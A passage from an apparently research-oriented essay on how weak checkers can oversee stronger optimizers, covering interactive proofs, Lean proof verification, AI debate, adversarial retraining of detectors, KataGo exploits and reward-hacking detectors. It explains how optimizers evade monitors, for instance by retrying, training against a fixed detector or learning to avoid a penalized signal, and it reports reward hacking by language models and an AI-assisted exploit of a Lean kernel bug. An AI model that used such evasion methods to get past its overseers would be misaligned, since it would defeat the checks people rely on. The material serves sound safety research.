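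A symmetry argument explains why a few validators are enough. Suppose we draw 99 validators and one more policy at random from the same pool. On any recorded journey, each of these 100 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the agent's policy, so the extra policy disagrees before all the validators at most 1% of the time. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to turn this into a guarantee for every policy that fits the recordings, including the expert's own. For policies that don't act randomly, the bounds depend on the task's length only through its total possible cost and the complexity of the policies.

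They tested a simplified version in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The agent trained without wind, and the test added a sideways wind and a stronger initial push. In each of 20 trials, the agent had three validators and 30 recordings from each environment. As they raised the amount of disagreement needed to stop the agent, the agent soon almost never stopped in calm conditions, but its stopping rate in the wind fell much more slowly. At a suitable threshold, it detected the wind reliably and handed control to the expert.

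Stopping isn't always safe, since a car can't just stop steering on a motorway. Goel and colleagues therefore also prove a bound on the total cost when the expert takes over, as the mentor does for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. This bound accounts for cases where the agent has already put the car in a position from which even the expert can't recover.

The recordings from the test environment have to come from an expert, which limits how far the result extends to a more capable optimizer. They show the learner which situations arise when someone competent acts there. An optimizer that pursues plans no expert would think of will reach situations that none of the recordings contain, and the learner didn't choose its validators to disagree in those situations. The theorem also assumes that the environment doesn't change after the learner chooses its validators, so it doesn't cover an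 opponent that studies the stopping rule and then steers the agent into situations where all the validators agree.

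## Whether checking can be easier than finding

A designer can also require the optimizer to supply evidence that each plan is safe, rather than looking for signs of novelty. The system then carries out a plan only if a checker accepts the evidence. A weak checker could constrain a strong optimizer this way, provided that checking takes much less ability than finding. If the checker never accepts bad evidence, no unsafe plan gets through, however hard the optimizer searches for one.

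Checking can be easier than finding in mathematics, where AI systems and proof checkers tested this on a very large scale in autumn 2026. It's much less clear what evidence could show that a concept such as "death" still applies.

### Certificates

A certificate is evidence that makes a claim quick to check. For example, Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that the prime factors of a huge number can be hard to find, but anyone who receives them can confirm the answer in a split second.

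NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have certificates like this. A question is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker V such that, for every input x:

- if the answer is yes, V accepts x together with some certificate w of polynomial length;
- if the answer is no, V rejects x together with every possible w.

V is sound if it never accepts a false claim. Soundness covers every string w, so it holds no matter who wrote the certificate or how long they searched for it. In the game that defines robustness, a sound signal would have ε = 0 against any optimizer.

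"No" answers are harder to certify than "yes" answers. If some values satisfy a list of conditions, those values are the certificate. Showing that no values do may require ruling out every combination, and most theorists believe that some claims of this kind have no short certificates. "This plan causes no concept breakdown" is also a claim that something doesn't exist, so it may be hard to certify too.

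### Soundness against an unlimited prover

A checker can establish more by asking questions than by reading a certificate. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether she did. If the colours differ, the friend can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the friend can only guess and will be right half the time, so the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is about one in a million.

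In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computation and access to random bits questions a prover who may have unlimited computation. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. The proof is sound if any prover has at most a small probability of making the verifier accept a false claim.

The same test works on distributions that are computationally indistinguishable to the verifier. A regulator who can't tell pseudorandom inspection schedules from coin flips could generate some of each and ask a more capable system which is which. Consistently right answers would prove that the two kinds differ, but wrong answers wouldn't prove that they are the same, because the system might be pretending that it can't tell them apart.

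Interactive proofs can also establish that something doesn't exist. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan discovered the main technique, now called the sum-check protocol, around 1990. Suppose n yes-or-no settings determine whether a plan causes a breakdown, and a formula describes the bad combinations. The verifier turns the formula into a polynomial g by replacing "not x" with 1 − x, "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with x + y − xy. This makes g equal to 1 for bad combinations and 0 for all others. If there are no bad combinations, g adds up to 0 over all 2^n of them. The protocol does all arithmetic modulo a prime p larger than 2^n:

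1. The prover states the total. It also sends a polynomial s in the first variable alone, which it claims is the sum of g over all settings of the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the total.
3. The verifier picks a random number r below p. The prover must now show that s(r) is the correct sum when the first variable equals r.
4. They repeat this for each remaining variable. At the end every variable has a random value, and the verifier computes g at that point without help.

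For example, suppose a breakdown occurs only when two switches are both on, so g = xy and the true total is 1. A lying prover claims that it is 0. The correct polynomial for the first switch is x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, not 0, so the prover has to send a different one, such as the constant 0. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so if p is 101, the chance that the two polynomials agree at the random r is at most 1 in 101. If they don't agree, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. Over both rounds, the chance that the lie goes undetected is at most 2 in 101.

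The chance of a successful lie is at most nd/p, where d is the highest power of any variable in g. With n = 100 variables, d = 10 and a prime p near 2^128, this bound is about 3 in 10^36. Checking every combination directly would take about 10^30 evaluations.

Adi Shamir soon extended the technique to every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class called PSPACE. This is exactly the kind of robustness needed against a more capable party, since the prover may have unlimited computation and know the verifier's code, as long as it can't predict the random numbers. The proof doesn't depend on assumptions about which problems are hard, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect it.

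The difficulty falls on the honest prover, which has to add up g over 10^30 combinations to produce its answers unless it knows a shortcut. A system may have a safe plan that it can't prove is safe, and rejecting that plan would be a false alarm.

### A checker with no insight

Mathematicians already rely on a sound certificate checker in Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing proofs that a computer can check). Freer and Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel is a fixed program that applies the rules of logic to each step. It requires no mathematical insight, and it checks a proof from an AI system exactly as it checks one from a student.

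On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

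*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how Lean's users certified the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Experts had already vetted that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted an exported copy of the proof, which couldn't run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

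Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a second kernel separately checked all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors. Rubinstein is also writing an explanation for human readers, but the 265-page draft still assumes thirteen hypotheses without proof. So mathematicians could know that the theorem was true before they had a readable argument for it.

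In September 2026, Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It took 11 days and has 13 million lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). For comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took people about 20 years of work and has about 500,000 lines.

Checking on this scale takes substantial computing resources. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena Project to teach mathematicians Lean, ran out of memory trying to compile the Fermat proof. He succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). But more memory is much easier to obtain than the ability to find the proof.

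### Whether the statement says what people meant

Lean's kernel can certify that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena therefore recommends more than running the code of an AI-generated Lean proof. Readers should also confirm that the code proves the theorem it is supposed to prove, that this theorem means the same as the version in ordinary mathematical language, and that the proof doesn't rely on a bug in the checker.

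One of Buzzard's examples, that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3, looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake does little harm because a false statement can't be proved.

A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version that replaced exact equality with a subtraction that stops at zero, so that 6 − 20 counts as 0. The primes 3 and 3 then count as adding up to every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels in the test correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true.

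The Riemann hypothesis avoided this problem because its statement is short and experts had checked it beforehand. Other statements are much longer. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

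Matching a whole written argument to its formal version is harder still. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether a program ever stops. It also shows that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't match the written proof it accompanied. The kernel's check of the formal theorem doesn't depend on this match, but a reader can't use that check as evidence for each step of the written proof.

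### Bugs in the checker

A proof checker based on sound logic can still have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about number sequences generated by a simple rule. It passed Lean's kernel by exploiting a missing check. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. De Moura (2026) says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report.

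Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as evidence against relying on a second checker, and knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura partly answered this by reporting that an OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them.

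Lean's developers can do more than patch each bug after someone finds it, because "valid proof" has an exact definition, which "human happiness" lacks. Patching alone would leave them in the same position as the programmers in Arbital's story, who ban heroin and then cocaine. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision. It comes with a proof that everything it accepts is true in a standard model of set theory, assuming that set theory is consistent. This proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm. Compiler bugs could still matter, so the developers also made a version in another programming language, Rust.

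Optimizers have not yet put much pressure on this system. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), con-leche's main developer, reports knowing of no AI agent that had tried to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

### What a certificate for a concept would have to prove

A single example can prove that a concept has broken down. A doctor who distrusts the old test for death need only point to a heart transplant patient who wakes up the next day. But proving that a plan causes no breakdown requires checking all its relevant consequences.

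A reader of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, an essay by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, makes the same distinction. The reader argues that displaying a plan doesn't make it easy to confirm that it contains no hidden message, and that checking that a sequence of actions isn't the first half of a strategy for taking over the world may be as hard as a problem in PSPACE.

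Interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, so this kind of difficulty doesn't rule out checking by a weak verifier. But the sum-check protocol starts from a formula that defines a breakdown, and the prover and verifier must also agree on a model of how the plan affects the world. If designers could write a definition of death that worked in every future case, they could give it to the system directly and wouldn't need to rely on the learned concept.

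Wentworth illustrates the problem in the discussion of another essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. An AI gives a shopper a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is best by the shopper's long-term values. Every step may be valid, but the shopper doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct.

A designer could require the system to certify only a narrow condition. For example, a hospital system might have to prove that no machine is supporting a patient's circulation or breathing before it applies the old test for death. Such certificates help against an optimizer that exploits known kinds of breakdown, but they offer no guarantee against kinds that nobody has described.

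### Proofs about where samples came from

A certificate could also concern the source of the cases instead of the concept. For example, a system might claim that this year's cases have the same distribution as its training data. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur, 2018) introduced proofs in which a verifier draws a few samples and an untrusted prover supplies information about the whole distribution.

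The prover can send a full table of probabilities, and the verifier only has to test whether the samples fit. For instance, the prover might claim that cases fall evenly into a million categories. The verifier draws 5,000 samples and counts the pairs that share a category. There should be about 12.5 such pairs if the claim is true, and about 25 if the cases fall evenly into only half the categories. With N categories, tests of this kind take around √N samples, multiplied by a factor that depends on the required precision.

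Chiesa and Gur prove that a single written proof can reduce the number of samples a verifier needs to about the square root of what it would need alone, but no further. For some properties, interaction can save exponentially more if the verifier keeps its coin flips secret, as the woman in the two-ball example does.

Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying the Unseen*, apply the approach to properties such as entropy and the number of categories that occur. For N possible categories, estimating these without help takes about N/log N samples, or roughly 72,000 for a million categories, ignoring constants. With help from an untrusted prover, it takes about √N, or 1,000. In later work they extend this saving to every property that a computer could decide quickly from the full table. The extended version is sound only against provers with feasible computing power, and it relies on a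 standard cryptographic assumption.

These proofs let a weak verifier use the knowledge of a stronger system without trusting it. But they tolerate small differences between distributions. If the tolerance is 1%, one plan in a hundred can come from any distribution, and an optimizer may need only one such plan. The savings also don't help enough when N is very large. With one category for each possible small colour image, √N is still about 10^3,699. Finally, a familiar distribution can contain breakdowns, such as heart transplants among ordinary deaths.

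### Wentworth and Christiano on checking in general

Researchers disagree about how far people can rely on checking being easier than finding when claims are informal. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth objects that the intuition comes from problems in NP, where checking is easy by definition. He gives the halting problem as a counterexample. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop.

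Paul Christiano replied that a checker doesn't have to handle every program. If it isn't obvious that a program halts, the checker can reject it and ask for a clearer one. Similarly, it is hard to tell whether a pile of sand is over six inches tall if it is 6.0000001 inches tall, but the checker can ask for a taller pile. People can review papers more easily than they can write them, and catching a fraud often takes a tiny fraction of the effort of committing it.

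Wentworth answered that an adversary will look for programs that seem obviously fine to the checker but aren't. Reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers can miss errors without serious consequences. He thinks almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error meant death.

Christiano accepted that it is much harder to confirm that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software. His case rests instead on checking a specific report of a flaw. Someone who reports a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the program. He had looked at entries in a contest for programs with deliberately hidden flaws, and laypeople could recognize the flaws fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He asked for examples where this fails. Wentworth thought that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. Another reader observed that confirming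 and fixing one flaw after another never shows that none remain.

Sending back unclear proposals also adds risk with a novelty signal, because each abstention allows a retry. In the worked example with 10,000 plans, retries raised the risk from 1% to 63%. Retries are harmless with a sound checker, since it accepts no breakdowns. But a human reviewer who finds 1% of breakdowns "obviously fine" gives a determined optimizer the same opportunity that a novelty signal does.

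*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* says that Christiano believes checking is generally easy, and attributes much of his disagreement with its author to that belief. Several commenters said this misrepresented him, and one pointed out that checking can be easier than finding without being easy. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato give a precise sense in which finding true claims about programs is harder than checking given ones. They also prove a general limit on both tasks.

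A designer needs checking to be easy enough for the checker they have. If a person can't recognize a breakdown, it doesn't help that finding the plan was even harder. Wentworth argues that a single property can block the approach if it is hard to check and necessary for survival. One of his candidates is whether a system's notion of "human" or "dead" generalizes the way people's do.

### Debate

Christiano's argument about reported flaws suggests using a second AI to find them. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei propose training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. If one says that a plan causes no breakdown, the other can win by describing a breakdown that the judge recognizes, so the judge has to assess only one consequence of the plan instead of all of them.

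Debate can also make a very long argument manageable. One side splits its argument in half, the other says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half. Twenty rounds reduce a million-step argument to a single step, which the judge can check. Irving and his co-authors show that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE this way. If the same judge had only a certificate to read, without a debate, it could settle only questions in NP.

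They also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits, in which the judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns revealing them. The task is simple, and the debaters could see exactly where the evidence was.

Perfect play is a demanding assumption. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the error. For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains one. The honest debater can quickly test whether the number is prime and learn that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal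 the factors. To find the smaller factor, the honest debater would have to choose the correct half of the range about 1,000 times in a row, and the chance of doing so by guessing is about 1 in 10^300.

In this case the honest debater can explain the test to the judge. A question about people or politics may have no such shortcut, and the judge would see a long argument in which nobody can find a mistake. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the mistake is.

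In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a protocol to address this. A prover divides its claim into parts, and an estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks one part, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. An estimator that can't find the error can spread its doubt across the parts, and a prover that can't find it either has no reliable way to show which estimate is wrong. The honest side therefore needs only about as much computing power as its opponent, rather than enough to solve an intractable problem.

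This guarantee requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion is true only if 1,000 independent steps are all true. If each step has a 99.9% probability of being true, the conclusion has a probability of about 37%, but if each has a 99.99% probability, the conclusion's rises to about 90%. Hardly anyone could tell 99.9% from 99.99% for an informal step. The claim that none of a plan's consequences breaks a concept may often lack a stable argument too, because one bad consequence is enough to make it false.

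The judge also has to decide the last step correctly. In a debate about whether a plan would kill people, that step might be whether a patient with a beating heart and a destroyed brain is dead. The debaters can point the judge to this case, but the answer would still differ under California and New Jersey law.

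## Detectors that grow with the optimizer

When nobody can prove that a plan is safe, a designer can still improve the detector each time the optimizer improves. The designer hopes that the optimizer never reaches the cases the detector still misses.

### The retraining game

This turns the single game into one with many rounds:

1. The optimizer searches for high-scoring plans that the current detector accepts.
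2. People, or systems they trust, look through those plans and label the breakdowns.
3. The designer retrains the detector to flag these breakdowns without raising too many false alarms.
4. The optimizer, which may be more capable by now, searches again.

Within each round, the detector is still a fixed signal because the optimizer adapts after it does. Retraining also requires someone who can recognise the breakdowns the detector missed. The designer hopes the missed cases eventually run out.

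Retraining a detector against each new attack may not make it more robust. Suppose a system has three weak points, A, B and C, and a detector can watch only two of them without raising too many false alarms. It watches A and B, so the optimizer exploits C. The designer retrains it to watch B and C, and the optimizer switches to A. Each new detector stops the previous attack but misses the next one, so after 1,000 rounds the designer is no better off than at the start.

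### What an equilibrium would guarantee

The designer can do better by choosing at random which two weak points to watch, with each pair equally likely. The detector then catches a breakdown two times in three, whichever weak point the optimizer exploits. If the optimizer also picks its weak point at random, the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

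When one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy limits how often any opponent in the game can win. The limit also covers optimizers that aren't trying to evade the detector, since deliberate evasion is the worst case. An equilibrium would give the designer the strong kind of robustness, where one strategy works against every optimizer in the class.

But the limit may be too high to be useful. In the example, ε is 1/3, and no strategy for the designer can lower it. The limit also covers only the moves in the game, so if a more capable optimizer discovers a fourth weak point, the old equilibrium doesn't account for it.

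Training may not reach an equilibrium. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealized versions of self-play, where a program learns by playing against itself, provably converge to one. Practical versions may cycle through strategies when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Training can also stall because the optimizer fails to find a weakness, so the detector never learns to guard against it. Even at equilibrium, the detector can still be fooled, just as a simple pseudorandom generator can fool feasible discriminators.

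### Drawing the detector at random

The random strategy works only if the optimizer can't predict the draw. Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, explain why even a very accurate fixed detector fails against an attacker who has a copy of it. If the detector catches 99.9% of altered images, the attacker can produce a few thousand in private, keep the few that pass and submit only those. Fisher and colleagues propose building a large bank of detectors and drawing some of them at random for each input.

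The detectors, called fingerprints, each measure the average activity of 50 randomly chosen neurons in the last layers of an image classifier. An attack mainly changes the neurons that determine the label, so many others should still reflect the true class. When the classifier labels an image "toucan", the method checks whether the image's fingerprints are more like those of real toucans or those of altured images that the classifier misclassifies as toucans. With 20 fingerprints, the method detected 93.6% to 99.9% of altered images at false alarm rates of 1% to 5%.

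These results provide little evidence about the benefit of randomness. Fisher and colleagues used standard attacks that took no account of the detectors. They also used the 20 fingerprints that best separated the training images, instead of drawing a new random set for each input.

Drawing a detector at random from the bank may make evasion harder. Let m(x) be the share of detectors in the bank that miss a breakdown x. An optimizer that submits x then escapes detection with probability m(x), so to succeed more often than not, it has to find a breakdown that most of the detectors miss. An optimizer with a copy of the whole bank can search for such a breakdown directly.

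Randomness gives no protection when the detectors share a blind spot. If every detector in a bank checks only the traditional signs of death, all of them will miss the heart transplant patient, and m(x) is 1. Retries also weaken the protection, because the optimizer can resubmit a flagged plan until it draws a detector that misses the problem. A designer who uses random draws should therefore treat the first flag on a plan as final.

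### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a demanding test of whether a more capable player is harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training adversaries against a frozen copy of it. The adversaries could query the copy's neural network but not read its parameters.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained a new adversary against the patched program.

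The new adversary found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of games against the unpatched version when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

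Both adversaries beat KataGo even though they lose to amateurs. KataGo was far better at Go, but the adversaries could practise against a copy of it that didn't change. The sequence of attacks also resembles the nearest unblocked strategy problem, since patching one exploit led the search to another.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) then tested three defences. The first was the ring positions that KataGo's developers had already added to its training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of the retraining game. For the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table shows how often adversaries won, although the amount of search differs between figures.

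| Defence | Original ring adversary | Newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Low single digits | 90% |
| Different kind of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The adversary in the first row needed only 8% as much computation as the defence it beat. The one in the second row used 26% of the defended program's total and still won 42% of games when that program examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary beat KataGo with an unrelated trick, getting it to give away two stones for no benefit.

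In each of the nine rounds, the retrained program usually beat all the earlier adversaries, provided it searched ahead a little. But the adversaries kept finding new kinds of ring, with different sizes, positions or stones inside. People barely notice these differences and can easily teach a beginner the defence. The programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play teaches programs to judge which groups of stones are safe in a way that fails badly on rings. If so, this failure is a concept breakdown in a program that is superhuman on average.

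The defences did make attacks require more computation. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computation, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so faster ways of finding them would help. They also suggest updating the defence while the attacker is still learning, so that the attacker can't train against a fixed copy.

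Unlike a novelty signal, a Go program has to move and can't refer a difficult position to someone else. The experiments still show that a designer can't infer a detector's robustness from its general ability. An optimizer that moves last and can practise may beat a detector that is much more capable in every ordinary sense.

### Retraining on images and text

Retraining has worked better in some other settings. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) applied it to detectors of novel images. Before each round of training, the method scores 400,000 outside images and picks 100,000 that are hard for the current detector. It then alters some of them as an attacker would and trains the detector to flag them.

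With CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar images and a false alarm rate of 5%, a leading earlier detector missed 3.7% of unaltered novel images and 99.9% of those an attacker had slightly altered. The retrained detector missed 1.7% of the unaltered images and 20.6% of the altered ones. Both parts of the method mattered, since the detector missed about 99.9% under attack when trained without altered images and about 44% when trained with randomly chosen outside images.

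The training only partly protected the detector against attacks it did not include. When the attacker also added distortions such as blur, the detector missed 38.9%. When the familiar photographs came from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it missed 93.4%.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacking language model and a defending one against each other. In tests on a Llama model, the training cut the success rate from 42.5% to 9.1% for one adaptive attack that writes readable prompts. For GCG, an attack whose prompts need not be readable, the rate fell only from 42.8% to 24.4%. The training had focused on readable attacks.

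Developers also use a form of the retraining game when they train chat models on human feedback. They collect fresh judgements of the current model's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize the chat model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that reward hacking tended to decrease over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. But the result depended on which version of the chat model each round started from, and with some choices the chat model often failed to recover from early reward hacking even after the reward model improved.

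### A novelty signal inside the training objective

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested a novelty signal on language models during training. A chat model typically learns first from example conversations. Reinforcement learning then pushes this starting model towards answers that a reward model scores highly.

Miao and colleagues' reward model compresses each answer into a list of numerical features. Its training rewards features that help predict which answer people prefer and penalizes any other information they carry about the text. The signal measures how far an answer's features s are from those of the starting model's answers, using the Mahalanobis distance:

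D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

Here μ is the average of the starting model's features, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Unlike ordinary distance, this distance measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction.

For example, suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An answer 4 units from the average in the first feature has a distance of 4, while an answer 4 units from the average in the second has a distance of only 0.4, because deviations of that size are common there.

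If the starting model's features follow a bell curve, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. This gives a p-value, the chance that an answer from the starting model would be at least as far from the average. With two features, the p-value is e^(−D²/2), which is about 0.0003 for the first answer and 0.92 for the second. Miao and colleagues flag answers with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01, which for two features means a distance above about 3.03. If the bell-curve assumption holds, a threshold of 0.01 falsely flags 1% of the starting model's answers.

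The tests of the signal covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they showed known symptoms such as excessive caution, irrelevance or repetition. Hacked answers consistently had much larger distances than normal ones. The share of flagged answers stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as reward hacking set in.

The detector's success depended on the distance measure and on which reward model supplied the features. Euclidean distance and the angle between feature vectors did not clearly separate hacked answers from others. With a standard reward model's features, outliers were not reliably hacked answers.

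Miao and colleagues also put the distance into the training objective, so the chat model maximizes

reward − γ · D(s),

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those from the same method without the penalty. On prompts that test harmlessness, the penalized models won 35% to 44% of comparisons and lost 16% to 20%, with the rest tied. On prompts that test helpfulness, they won 26% to 32% and lost 19% to 28%. The share of flagged answers stayed low throughout training.

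The penalty makes that low share weaker evidence, because training against a signal can teach a system to avoid triggering it while keeping the behaviour the signal was meant to detect.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 answers are hacked and the signal catches 990 of them. Training with the penalty then cuts the number of hacked answers to 100, all of which the signal misses. Reward hacking has fallen by 90%, but the signal's miss rate has risen from 1% to 100%, so it shows zero hacked answers when there are 100.

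Nobody has shown that this happened in Miao and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4 also found fewer hacked answers after training with the penalty, and its judgements were not part of the objective. However, GPT-4 checked for a list of known symptoms, so it might have missed a new kind of hacking. Mahalanobis distance is also not robust in general. In the *ATOM* experiments, a detector based on it missed 27% of unaltered novel images and 95% of those altered to evade it.

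The chat model had no direct incentive to keep its distance small when it was trained without the penalty, so those results show that the signal can detect unintended reward hacking. Adding the penalty trains the model to keep the distance small, so a designer who wants an independent warning needs another signal that is used neither in training nor in choosing between training runs. Miao and colleagues suggest using the share of flagged answers to tune settings and decide when to stop, but picking the run with the fewest flags also favors runs in which the detector misses reward hacking.

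### How fast the detector has to grow

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how well reward models of different sizes withstand optimization. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its judgements, and then optimized language models against these imitations.

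The true reward rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, it closely followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Optimizing to four times the KL divergence at the peak would therefore cancel the entire gain. Larger reward models and more training data both improved the true reward.

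More surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion. The true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between measured and true reward was nearly the same. This suggests that a larger optimizer isn't automatically more dangerous when it searches equally hard. But the experiment compared only two sizes, both tiny by current standards, and neither model was likely to understand how its evaluator worked.

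*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as answer length, so greater capacity may remove some crude errors.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much data an evaluator needs to keep up. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the evaluator learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. If the optimizer's KL divergence is at most K nats, its average gain in true reward is at most

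σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit and may do harm.

Each extra nat of useful optimization therefore requires at least about 2.7 times as many comparisons, and about 7.4 times as many in the construction that Aouad and colleagues use to show that such gains are achievable. The evaluator can still hope to keep up, because the number of samples the optimizer needs also grows exponentially. An extra nat of best-of-N sampling requires about 2.7 times as many samples, so the number of comparisons has to grow roughly in proportion to somewhere between N and N². The optimizer still has an advantage, since a computer can generate samples easily while people have to judge the comparisons.

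Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. The square root of the logarithm of M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true reward, far more than a formula in which reward is proportional to M.

Aouad and colleagues' theorem assumes that the designer chooses the comparisons without knowing anything about the rewards. In the retraining game, the designer instead collects judgements on the answers the optimizer has found. This might need much less data, but they leave that question for future work.

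### Oversight across a capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a weaker overseer fares against a stronger opponent. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

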